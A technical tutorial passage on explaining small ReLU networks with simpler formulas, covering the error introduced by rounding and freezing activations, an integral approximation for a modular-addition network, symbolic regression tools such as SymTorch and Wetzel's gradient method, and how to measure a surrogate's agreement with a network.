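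A small approximation can remove the behavior we want to study. In ARC's ten-parameter network, setting the ratios r₊ and r₋ to exactly 1, a change of about 0.0005, changes the predicted class only for the pairs the network gets wrong. The resulting surrogate's labels agree with the network's 99.99% of the time, but it reproduces none of the network's errors.

Rounding to two decimals has the same effect on those two ratios. With many inputs, the rounding errors can also add up. Knauth's two-unit lending formula multiplies ReLU(u₁) by 5.50 and ReLU(u₂) by −3.78. Rounding all 112 numbers in u₁ and u₂ to two decimals changes each number by up to 0.005. With predictors between −1 and 1, this can shift u₁ and u₂ by up to 56 × 0.005 = 0.28 each. The bound on the change in z is then (5.50 + 3.78) × 0.28, or about 2.6, which is enough to change a prediction. If the rounding errors are independent,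 the typical change is at most about 0.14. Only the 2.6 bound is guaranteed, so a claim about every possible loan has to use it unless someone computes the actual errors.

When **dropping weak connections**, it is better to judge each one by its weight times the spread of its input than by its weight alone. Even a weight of 0.01 contributes 500 when the input is an income of $50,000. Adding the dropped term's average to the unit's bias also helps, and is the same as fixing that input at its mean for that unit only.

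Whole units can also matter more than they appear to. In the estimation contest, several teams saved computation by dropping units that were almost never active. According to jamesrahenry, one team found that units active once in a thousand times had a disproportionate influence on later layers. The team also found that dropping slightly too many units doubled the error and saved very little computation.

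**Freezing the activation pattern** replaces the network with the affine map of one region. In the seven-unit network from earlier sections, the pattern at a = 3, b = 2 gives 3a + 2b − 16. This formula is exact inside its region, but at the origin it gives −16 where the network gives 0. Each unit frozen in the wrong state contributes an error equal to the size of its weighted input times its output weight, so the error is small just across a boundary and grows with distance from it.

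Freezing works best for units that rarely change state. If a unit's weighted input is normally distributed with a mean two standard deviations above zero, the unit is off 2.3% of the time. Treating it as always on lowers its average output by only 0.0085 standard deviations.

### Replacing 512 units by an integral

The reductions so far remove one input or unit at a time. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) replaced an entire layer of ReLU units with a short trigonometric formula. Their network adds two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It has one logit for each of the 59 possible answers c. The network is a small transformer, but its attention weights are constant, so it is essentially a linear map followed by 512 ReLU units and another linear map. It answers all 3,481 pairs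 correctly.

Most of the units respond to a and b in waves. As a runs from 0 to 58, it shifts a unit's weighted input up and down approximately like cos(ka + φ), and b does the same. The frequency k is one of four values, 12, 18, 21 and 22, each times 2π/59. The phase φ differs from unit to unit. The two waves add up to

cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ) = 2cos(k(a − b)/2) cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first cosine on the right is the same for every unit with that frequency, so we can move its absolute value outside the ReLU and leave only its sign inside. The unit's output weights also form a wave, approximately cos(kc + 2φ), with twice the phase of the input wave.

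For one frequency, the layer therefore adds up many terms of the form ReLU(±cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ), each with its own phase and weight. Yip and colleagues treat each term as a thin rectangle whose width is the weight and whose height is the value at that phase. With enough phases around the circle, the total area approaches the integral over φ from −π to π.

The integral has a closed form. Measuring the phase from a different starting point, with θ = φ + k(a + b)/2, turns the integrand for the plus sign into ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ + k(c − a − b)). The part that contains sin 2θ cancels by symmetry. What remains is cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔. The minus sign gives the same result. Summed over the four frequencies, the formula for the logits is

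logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σ Aₖ |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

with one positive constant Aₖ for each frequency. The last cosine is largest when c is the correct answer. The factor in front is never zero, because 59 is odd. So the formula gives the correct class for every pair, and since the network does too, their label agreement is 100%.

#### How far off the integral is

Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2. The second half is linear and easy to tabulate, and its main wave integrates to zero, so a relative error would mean nothing for it. For the first half, they measured the difference between the sum and the integral by trying all inputs, and also proved an upper limit from the weights alone. Both numbers are relative to the average size of the integral:

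| frequency | measured error | proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The curve that the rectangles lie under never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its phase. The bound is the sum of these maximum errors over all rectangles, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of units and doesn't require running the network on any input.

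A bound below 1 is better than assuming the layer outputs zero. The proved bounds are below 1, but they are 10 to 16 times the measured errors because they don't account for excess width in one place canceling missing width next to it. The bounds are worse without the split into two halves. For the whole ReLU at frequency 12, the best bound is 0.55, which is larger than the integral's average size of 0.42, so it doesn't show that the approximation is better than assuming zero output.

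Yip and colleagues describe the phases as roughly uniform. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. Randomly scattered phases would have similarly uneven gaps, with a standard deviation about equal to the mean. With equal weights, that many random phases would typically give an error of about 0.3. The measured error of 0.05 is much smaller, which suggests that the trained weights compensate for the uneven gaps.

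#### The small waves it leaves out

The integral formula explains 86% of the variance in the network's logits (R² = 0.86). Deleting the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| raises this to 98%, even though the derivation includes that factor. When Yip and colleagues considered only the contribution of the |x|/2 halves, the formula explained 99% of the variance with the factor and 85% without it. So the integral describes that half very well, and the discrepancy comes from the other half.

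The cause is a second, much weaker wave in most units, with twice the main frequency. The weaker wave matters even though the main wave explains more than 96% of the variance in most units' weighted inputs, because the main wave cancels out of the linear half and the weaker one remains. There it contributes a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)). This term favours the correct answer most strongly where |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is close to zero, where the integral formula alone gives it only a narrow lead.

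The formulas with and without the factor predict the same class for all 3,481 pairs. They differ in how far the top logit leads the others, so only comparing the logits could have revealed the missing wave.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points to test whether the result held beyond a single network. In 100 of them, every relevant unit had the same main frequency in its input and output. Those 100 networks gave 358 pairs of network and frequency, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 in 82% of the pairs. The integral therefore describes most of the networks, but by no means all.

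Two more recent papers use similar averages for networks with idealised weights. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a and b have separate random phases, and the output phase is their sum. As the number of units D grows, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1. Each unit contributes between −2 and 2, so the average over D units has a standard deviation of at most 2/√D, which halves when D quadruples. For 512 units this bound is about 0.09, compared with an expected contribution of 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, to the correct class.

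*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) includes the case with square waves, which jump between +1 and −1, instead of cosines. The average contribution is again an integral over two phases, and it equals ¼ for the correct class and −¼ for a class half a turn away.

### The 32-parameter network

ARC's 32-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers 98.5% of the time. The network has approximate symmetries, so ARC shortened its analysis by reusing the result for one part of the network for another, which introduces a small error.

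ARC made two estimates of the accuracy this way, which require different amounts of computation because they rely on different symmetries. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions. This average error is roughly the same as that of sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is for the ten-parameter one.

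The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy. This network is a better classifier than the trained network but a misleading surrogate for it. The trained network is wrong on 1.5% of inputs, and the hand-built network classifies almost all of these correctly, so the two disagree on about 1.5% of inputs. The hand-built network reproduces less than 1% of the trained network's mistakes.

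### The 432-parameter network

The largest of the three networks has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input, and is correct 95.3% of the time. Over the ten steps, its units have 160 on/off states, which makes for too many linear pieces to list, so ARC instead looked for units with a recognisable role.

After rescaling, units 2 and 4 depend almost only on each other and on the latest number x. Rounding their weights to whole numbers gives

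- new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
- new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

The sum of the two old values, m, is never negative, so the new value of unit 2 is m. The new value of unit 4 is ReLU(x − m), which equals max(x, m) − m. The new sum is therefore max(x, m), so the two units together store the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

Two further units subtract the latest number. With rounded weights, new unit 7 is ReLU(m − x), the running maximum minus the latest number. New unit 6 is ReLU(unit 2 − x), which does the same but leaves out the second-to-last number. For the sequence 0.5, 2, 1, 3 the values are:

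| latest number | unit 2 | unit 4 | units 2 + 4 | unit 6 | unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, unit 7 is 1 and unit 6 is 0. Leaving out the second-to-last number, 2, lowers the maximum by 1, so 2 must be the largest number so far. Unit 1 combines the other four units into a maximum that leaves out the third-to-last number. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest.

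ARC extended the pattern into a hand-built network that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. It needs 22 hidden units, six more than the trained network, so the trained network must work at least partly differently. From the accuracies alone, the two networks must disagree on between 3.7% and 5.7% of inputs, and the hand-built network must be correct on at least 79% of the inputs that the trained network gets wrong.

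#### The error that nobody has added up

The rounded formulas cover five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. ARC also did not address the rounding error, which it notes becomes more significant for the more complex units.

Small errors can accumulate in a recurrent network because the same weights apply at every step and shift the result in the same direction. Suppose the weights into unit 2 are 0.98 instead of 1. The stored maximum then shrinks by 2% whenever the latest number is smaller. If the first number is 2 and the next nine are small, the stored maximum falls to about 1.67, and the network could treat a later 1.8 as a new maximum.

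ARC therefore has a good description of some of the units but no estimate of the network's accuracy based on that description. It has asked other researchers for a method that estimates the accuracy from the weights and does as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

#### Attempts by readers

Several readers took up the problem in the comments under ARC's post. One of them approximated what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step by

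a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. Each unit has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ in regular patterns. This reduces the whole history of the sequence to three variables.

The fit has an R² of 0.992, which leaves a typical error of about 9% of the standard deviation. For some subsets of the data, R² is closer to 0.95, which leaves an error of about 22%. The explanation of how the weights produce these coefficients was only partial, and most of the other units had not been examined.

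Another reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Since the inputs have a mean of zero, this applies the section's first reduction to eight inputs at once. It shows that the network's mistakes depend on the eight smaller numbers. A formula in only the two largest numbers and their positions may explain how the network finds the answer, but not why it fails on 4.7% of sequences. The same reader found that removing almost any unit hurts accuracy badly, so dropping units is not a workable way to shorten this formula.

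The reader then tried freezing the activation pattern. After a large number arrives, the on/off states over the following steps are quite stable. With those states fixed, each step is linear, and the steps combine by multiplication into a single matrix that maps the hidden values just after the second of the two large numbers arrives to the logits. There is one matrix for each ordered pair of positions of the largest and second-largest numbers, or 90 in all.

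These matrices are simple for their size. Three directions in the space of hidden values account for 94–98% of the variance in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when the second-largest comes first.

Someone replying in the thread asked whether the argument could become an estimate of the accuracy. That would require deducing both such regularities and the frozen sequences from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Each sequence is exact only for inputs that satisfy its inequalities, so the estimate would have to include how often the smaller numbers cause those inequalities to fail.

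## Fitting a formula to the network's outputs by symbolic regression

The reader who described part of ARC's 432-parameter network in three variables found the formula by fitting it to recorded runs. Symbolic regression automates that approach. It searches for a formula using recorded inputs and outputs instead of the weights, so a large network is not much harder to handle than a small one, but the result depends heavily on the sample of runs.

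### Searching and choosing

A search program stores each candidate formula as a tree of operators, variables and constants, and usually measures the formula's complexity by counting the nodes. The formula |x| − 1 has four nodes: the minus sign, the absolute value, x and 1. The formula x² − 1 has five when written as x · x − 1.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe a software package that applies this kind of search to trained networks. The search itself runs on PySR, an earlier program by Cranmer, which breeds formulas in five steps:

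1. Start with several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compare them on error and complexity. The better one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy by replacing, adding or removing a node, or by exchanging branches with the runner-up. Whether the change stays depends partly on chance and partly on how good the new formula is.
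4. After a set number of these contests, simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and adjust their constants.
5. Repeat, and now and then move formulas from one population to another.

Along the way, PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. The output is a list that runs from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. Each formula on it gets a score:

score = −log(error ÷ error of the next shorter formula) ÷ increase in complexity

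A high score means that a few extra nodes removed a large share of the error.

SymTorch's *SymbolicModel Demo* prints such a list for a ReLU network with five inputs, x₀ to x₄, and three hidden layers of 64 units. These are some of the rows, with rounded constants:

| complexity | formula | mean squared error | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₄ | 8.09 | – |
| 2 | −2.304 | 0.557 | 2.68 |
| 6 | 2x₄ − 3.299 | 0.098 | 0.46 |
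| 8 | x₀ + 2x₄ − 3.798 | 0.021 | 1.39 |
| 9 | x₀ + 2.383x₄ − 3.989 | 0.0093 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 2.383(0.242 exp(x₀) − 1.879 + x₄) | 0.0062 | 0.40 |

In this run a constant counts as two nodes and exp as three, which is how the last formula reaches 15.

Tan and colleagues write that PySR picks the formula with the highest score. Here that would be the constant −2.304, which scores well only because the formula before it fits so badly. PySR's default setting avoids this by first discarding every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list. This leaves only the formulas with a complexity of 15 or more, and the one with 15 has the highest score.

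The fitted formula has three constants, compared with the network's 8,769 weights and biases. Its mean squared error is about 1% of the variance in the network's outputs, so its typical error is about a tenth of the outputs' standard deviation.

The training data for this network were noisy values of x₀² + 3 sin x₄ − 4. When the demo runs the same search directly on that expression, it recovers the expression with an error of about 10⁻¹⁴. When run on the network's outputs, the search returned an exponential in place of x₀². A different run, listed on the same page, returned x₀ sin x₀ instead. All the inputs were between 0 and 1, where the three curves bend upwards similarly, and the network had learned the formula imperfectly.

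The choice of operators also matters for a ReLU network. By default, SymTorch searches with addition, multiplication, 1/x, sin and exp. No combination of these can equal |x| − 1 on both sides of zero, because they only produce curves without kinks. To recover the network's function exactly, a user has to add an absolute value or a maximum to the list.

### Fitting one part at a time

SymTorch can work on a whole network or on one component. It runs the network on sample data, records the component's inputs and outputs, and fits a separate formula to each output. For a classifier, this means one formula per logit, or a single formula for the logit difference if there are two classes. The formulas can then replace the component, and the rest of the network can continue training around them. This further training produces a new network, so the result is no longer a surrogate for the original.

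Fitting a network's components separately makes the search much shorter. Suppose a network applies one function to the result of another, and each could be any of 1,000 candidates. There are a million combinations to consider when fitting both together, but only 2,000 formulas when fitting them separately. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* used this idea in 2020 to extract force laws from networks trained on interacting particles.

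The number of input variables is harder to work around. Tan and colleagues faced this problem when they fitted formulas to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. Each layer contains a non-ReLU feed-forward block with 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs. They projected a block's inputs onto the 32 directions in which the data varied most and its outputs onto eight directions, then fitted eight formulas in 32 variables.

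They then compared three changes: deleting blocks, keeping them but adding both projections, and replacing them with the projections and formulas. The table gives the increase in perplexity from the unmodified model's 10.79. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that come next.

| blocks changed | deleted | projection alone | projection and formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
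| 1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 3.82 | 2.96 | 2.55 |
| 7 | 9.26 | 10.06 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 40.8 | 58.7 | 19.7 |

For up to three blocks, the formulas worsen performance hardly any further than the projection already had. Tan and colleagues conclude that reducing the variables was the limiting step, and the table supports this. But the table is weaker evidence about the formulas than it seems. Deleting one block outright worsens performance by only 0.57, so the projection had already lost most of what the block contributed, leaving little for the formulas to reproduce. From four blocks on, the formulas perform better than the projected originals, so they can't simply be reproducing them.

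The experiment also started with the blocks where the formulas did the least damage. In the model's second layer, tested on its own, the projection raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas by 1,982.

### Formulas for one neighbourhood

Fitting the formula only near one input also makes the search easier. LIME does this with a linear formula. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, uses symbolic regression instead. It fits the formula to the nearest real examples and to random points around the chosen input, and gives less weight to random points further away.

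Tan and colleagues compared the two on six classification datasets. For each dataset, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units and picked five inputs at random. They tested each local formula on 500 new points from the same neighbourhood. The averages below are calculated from their results for the individual inputs. KL divergence measures how far the formula's class probabilities are from the network's at the chosen input, and is zero when they are equal. Label agreement covers the whole neighbourhood, with nearer points counting more.

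| dataset | variables | KL divergence: LIME | SLIME | label agreement: LIME | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 70% | 100% |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 33% | 99% |
| Wine | 13 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 62% | 100% |
| German credit | 61 | 1.32 | 0.00 | 81% | 81% |
| Adult (income) | 108 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 67% | 85% |

SLIME is clearly ahead of LIME, but not on every metric. On the Adult data, its average cross-entropy, another measure of error in the probabilities, is 3.72 against LIME's 0.69, although the paper claims that SLIME wins on all predictive metrics. A single input with a cross-entropy of 15.94 accounts for most of this. At 18 of the 30 inputs, both methods matched the network's labels throughout the neighbourhood.

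How much of SLIME's lead comes from using curved formulas is unclear. The comparison also included two regression datasets, where LIME's R² was below −6 at nine of the ten inputs. A constant has an R² of about zero, and a constant is a linear formula, so a line fitted to points from the test neighbourhood would not do this badly. LIME, which ran on its default settings, had probably fitted its lines over a different range of inputs. (SLIME's R² was also negative at four of the ten.)

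The experiment did not include a much stronger linear baseline for a ReLU network, the affine map computed from its weights and activation pattern. This map gives the exact logits until the input crosses into another region.

### Why output values are the wrong target for a classifier

The surrogate x² − 1 has the same sign as the network's output d = |x| − 1 at every input, but a search that compares output values would assign it a large error. The surrogate equals (d + 1)² − 1, which always rises when d rises.

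*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) starts from the problem that a network's output can be hard to fit with a formula even when its decision rule is simple. Suppose a network classifies inputs by a simple quantity g(x). Because training rewards correct classification, the network's logit difference f may be φ(g(x)) for any increasing function φ. A formula for f would then have to describe φ as well as g, and φ can be arbitrarily complicated without affecting the decision rule.

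But f and g have the same level sets, the curves or surfaces on which a function is constant. The gradient, the list of a function's slopes in each input, is perpendicular to the level set. By the chain rule, ∇f = φ′(g)∇g, so φ changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Wetzel therefore divides each gradient by its length and searches for a formula T that minimises the average of

‖∇f/‖∇f‖ − ∇T/‖∇T‖‖²

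which equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

For example, take g = x₁² + 2x₂² and f = g³ − 1. At (1, 1), the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of f is 27 times that, (54, 108). Dividing each gradient by its length gives (0.447, 0.894) for both, so g has no error, even though g is 3 and f is 26 there. The candidate x₁² + x₂² has the gradient (2, 2), which becomes (0.707, 0.707) when divided by its length, so its error is 0.103.

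The full procedure removes the final sigmoid, keeps the inputs that the network assigns a probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999, computes the gradients at those inputs and runs a modified version of PySR. The gradients contain no information about constants, so the class threshold is lost. One can recover it afterwards by finding the value of T at which the network changes its prediction.

#### Results

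Wetzel tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For each network, a known rule labelled 10,000 points, of which 8,000 served for training and the rest for validation:

| rule behind the labels | formula found |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after undoing a distortion |
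| x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 1/5 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

In the paper, the second formula has a minus sign before 0.712, but the squared version that Wetzel derives from it requires a plus. The formula matches well only where both inputs are positive, because the true boundary is almost straight there.

Wetzel describes the last result as a failure to learn the division. It is still exactly right as a decision rule, because the denominator is positive and so the ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0. But the difference is not a function of the ratio, so the two are not distortions of each other in Wetzel's sense. Labels determine where the logit difference is zero, but not its magnitude elsewhere. Using only inputs close to the boundary would reduce this problem, because two smooth functions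 with the same boundary and the same positive side have the same gradient direction at every boundary point where neither gradient is zero.

Fitting formulas directly to the labels, without a network, recovered three of the six rules, including their thresholds. But this cannot replace studying the network, because it may find a different rule from the one the network uses. In a seventh experiment, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other. The direct fit returned x₁x₂, which is enough to separate the classes, but the gradient search showed that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The two rules can disagree on inputs where only one product is above 1, and the data contained no such inputs.

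#### What matching gradients leaves open

Wetzel also gives a proof of the converse, that functions with the same gradient directions everywhere are distortions of each other, but the proof doesn't account for level sets that consist of separate parts. Let g = x₁x₂, and let f equal g everywhere except where both inputs are negative, where f = g + g². The gradient directions are identical, but f > 1 requires g > 1 where both inputs are positive and only g > 0.618 where both are negative. No single threshold on x₁x₂ gives the same classes as f > 1, so the labels need a separate check even when the gradient directions match perfectly.

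ReLU networks cause another difficulty because their gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the edges. In the seven-unit network, it is (3, 2) throughout the piece that contains a = 3, b = 2. The level sets consist of straight segments, so a formula with curved level sets can match the gradient's directions only on average. Wetzel found that such gradients produce artefacts and recommends training with ELU, a smoother activation function that replaces the zero half of ReLU with exp(z) − 1. This doesn't help explain an existing ReLU classifier.

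Patel and Wetzel extended the method to quantities inside a network in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024). The extended method also requires formulas that have gradients.

### Compared with rewriting the weights

| | rewriting the weights | fitting the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| needs | every weight | a way to run the network, and for Wetzel's method its gradients |
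| length | depends on the number of units or pieces | up to the user |
| outside the sampled inputs | equal to the network on the stated domain | unknown |
| guarantee | equality, by algebra | none without a separate proof |

The network in the SymTorch demo has 192 hidden units, so an exact formula for it would probably be unreadable. The fitted formula is one line long and shows at a glance that only x₀ and x₄ matter much. It is the better choice for anyone who wants a rough idea of what the network does.

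The formula should not be used far from the data, though. At x₀ = 10, its exponential term alone is about 12,700. A ReLU network's output can't keep growing exponentially, because it is affine along any straight line after the last kink. Formulas with division can fail even closer to the data. One of the SLIME formulas for the diabetes data matched 97% of the network's labels in its neighbourhood, but contains a multiple of 1/(x₆ − 0.12), which diverges as x₆ approaches 0.12.

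A fitted formula can also do the network's task better than the network does. Tan and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a single trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and replaced it with three fitted equations. On that trajectory, the mean squared error rose from 8.2 to about 15.6, but averaged over 200 new trajectories, the equations predicted the system much better than the network did. The equations are therefore useful for studying the Lorenz system, but misleading about how the network behaves on new trajectories.

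The two routes can be combined. In the XOR network, the weights show that the output depends only on s = x₁ + x₂, so the search can use this one variable without losing information. If the search may only use addition, multiplication by constants and maxima, every formula it returns is itself a ReLU network. The difference between the formula and the original network is then also piecewise linear, so the methods for finding linear pieces apply to it.

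## Measuring agreement between formula and network on samples

The quickest way to check a formula, however it was found, is to run it and the network on the same inputs and compare the results. This works for networks of any size, but the outcome depends heavily on the inputs chosen and the quantities compared.

### What to compare

The ten-parameter classifier is a convenient test case because its closed form gives every measure exactly. With the example weights u = v = 1, a = d = 0.5 and b = 1.5, raising c from 1.5 to 1.52 moves the point where the network changes its prediction from x₁ = x₀ to x₁ = 1.01x₀ for positive x₀. For negative x₀, nothing changes.

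One possible surrogate is 2(x₀ − x₁), the formula for the hand-set network that makes no mistakes. It predicts a different class from the network it approximates only where x₀ is positive and x₁ lies between x₀ and 1.01x₀. This wedge has an angle of about 0.00498 radians, so it contains 1 in 1,263 pairs of standard normal inputs.

These are the usual measures:

- label agreement, the share of inputs on which both predict the same class
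- the mean absolute logit error
- the largest logit error
- R², which is 1 minus the mean squared logit error divided by the variance of the network's logit difference
- label agreement among inputs close to the decision boundary

An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and a formula that always outputs the network's average output scores 0. With more than two classes, comparing differences between logits is best, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the labels nor the probabilities.

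The table compares three surrogates for the network with c = 1.52. "Near the boundary" means that x₁ is within 5% of x₀, which is true of 1.6% of inputs.

| surrogate | label agreement | near the boundary | mean absolute logit error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(x₀ − x₁) | 99.92% | 95% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 1.29(x₀ − x₁) | 99.92% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1.405x₀ − 1.166x₁ + 0.007 | 97.1% | 56% | 0.14 | 0.99 |

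The first two surrogates, 2(x₀ − x₁) and 1.29(x₀ − x₁), differ only in scale and always predict the same class. Changing the coefficient from 2 to 1.29 raises R² from 0.68 to 0.98.

The third surrogate is the linear function with the smallest mean squared error. It matches the network's logits best of the three, but its labels have 36 times as many disagreements with the network's as those of the other two. Its decision boundary is close to x₁ = 1.2x₀, and near the network's own boundary its labels match the network's only slightly more often than chance. Choosing the formula with the highest R² would therefore give the worst class predictions of the three.

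The largest logit error is meaningful only for a stated range of inputs. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the surrogate 2(x₀ − x₁) has a largest error of 1.5, at (−1, 1), where it gives −4 and the network gives −2.5. Over all normal inputs the error has no maximum, because doubling the inputs doubles the error. The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

Label agreement can also be high just because the network predicts the same class for most inputs. If a network flags 1% of inputs as fraud, a formula that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time. Computing agreement separately for each class the network predicts reveals the problem, because agreement on the flagged inputs is 0%.

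### Agreement with the network is not accuracy

The surrogate 2(x₀ − x₁) is always right about which number is smaller, while the network is wrong on 1 pair in 1,263. The two therefore disagree exactly on the pairs the network gets wrong.

Researchers in knowledge distillation, who train one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), call the student's agreement with the teacher "fidelity". *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) points out that high agreement can come from accuracy alone. If two networks are right on 75% and 95% of the same inputs, they must agree on at least 70% of them, even if neither was trained to imitate the other.

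They therefore add a control, which works equally well for formulas. To apply it, one trains a second network separately on the same task, fits a formula to it by the same procedure, and compares both networks' formulas with the first network. If both formulas agree with the first network equally often, the agreement reflects what the two networks have in common, such as classifying most samples correctly.

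Stanton and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as their teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. Agreement on test images passed 99% for a small network that classified handwritten digits, but stayed far lower for a larger one that classified photographs into 100 classes. Giving the student more images to imitate raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy, because the student trained on fewer images had been more accurate than the teacher.

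Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small image datasets, students that agreed more with their teacher gained more accuracy from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and accuracy gains in language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. So accuracy can't substitute for agreement, and one has to measure both.

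#### The linearity score

A surrogate can also match most of a network's behaviour and miss the part that made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures this for ReLU networks that predict a number instead of a class. His linearity score is the R² between the network's outputs and those of a linear surrogate fitted to them:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

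where f is the network, g is the surrogate and E is the average over inputs. He then scored the network, the surrogate and an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the data against the true values:

| data | linearity score | network's R² | surrogate's R² | linear regression's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

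The function x sin x is symmetric about zero, so the best line through it is flat and explains none of its variance. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, yet it predicts costs worse than a linear regression fitted without the network. The network's advantage over linear regression was in the 8% that the surrogate misses.

The drop is suspiciously large, however. If both linear models were least-squares fits on the data used to score them, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would have to come from the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. That part would be 0.11 out of a total error of 0.13, and subtracting it would raise the network's R² to 0.98. More likely, the surrogate was not the best linear fit on the test data. The general point holds either way, because even the best linear surrogate can't predict better than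 the best linear regression on the same data.

### How many samples

Comparing 2(x₀ − x₁) with the network on 1,000 random pairs has about a 45% chance of showing no disagreement. The two agree on each pair with probability 1,262/1,263, and (1,262/1,263)^1,000 is about 0.45.

If the formula and the network agree on all N independent samples, their true disagreement rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreements is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

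Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding from little data that a treatment is harmless. The same caution applies here:

| samples | chance of seeing no disagreement | 95% bound after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.30% |
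| 4,000 | 4% | 0.075% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.030% |

The true rate is 0.079%. Only the last two bounds are below it, and a test of that size rarely comes out clean.

The rule also gives the number of samples a test needs. Showing that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no disagreements. ARC's trained network differs from a perfect classifier on about 1 pair in 13,000, so a test needs about 39,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one difference.

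The bound assumes that the samples are independent, come from the distribution the claim is about, and were not used to choose the formula. The last condition is easy to violate with symbolic regression, which returns a list of candidates. Suppose 20 formulas each have a disagreement rate of 0.3%, and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 5% chance of matching the network on all 1,000 test samples, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. Choosing the formula first and then testing it on fresh samples avoids this problem.

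### Aiming the samples

Most random samples fall on inputs where nobody would expect the formula and the network to disagree. Looking for the network's decision boundary is a much faster way to find the error in 2(x₀ − x₁).

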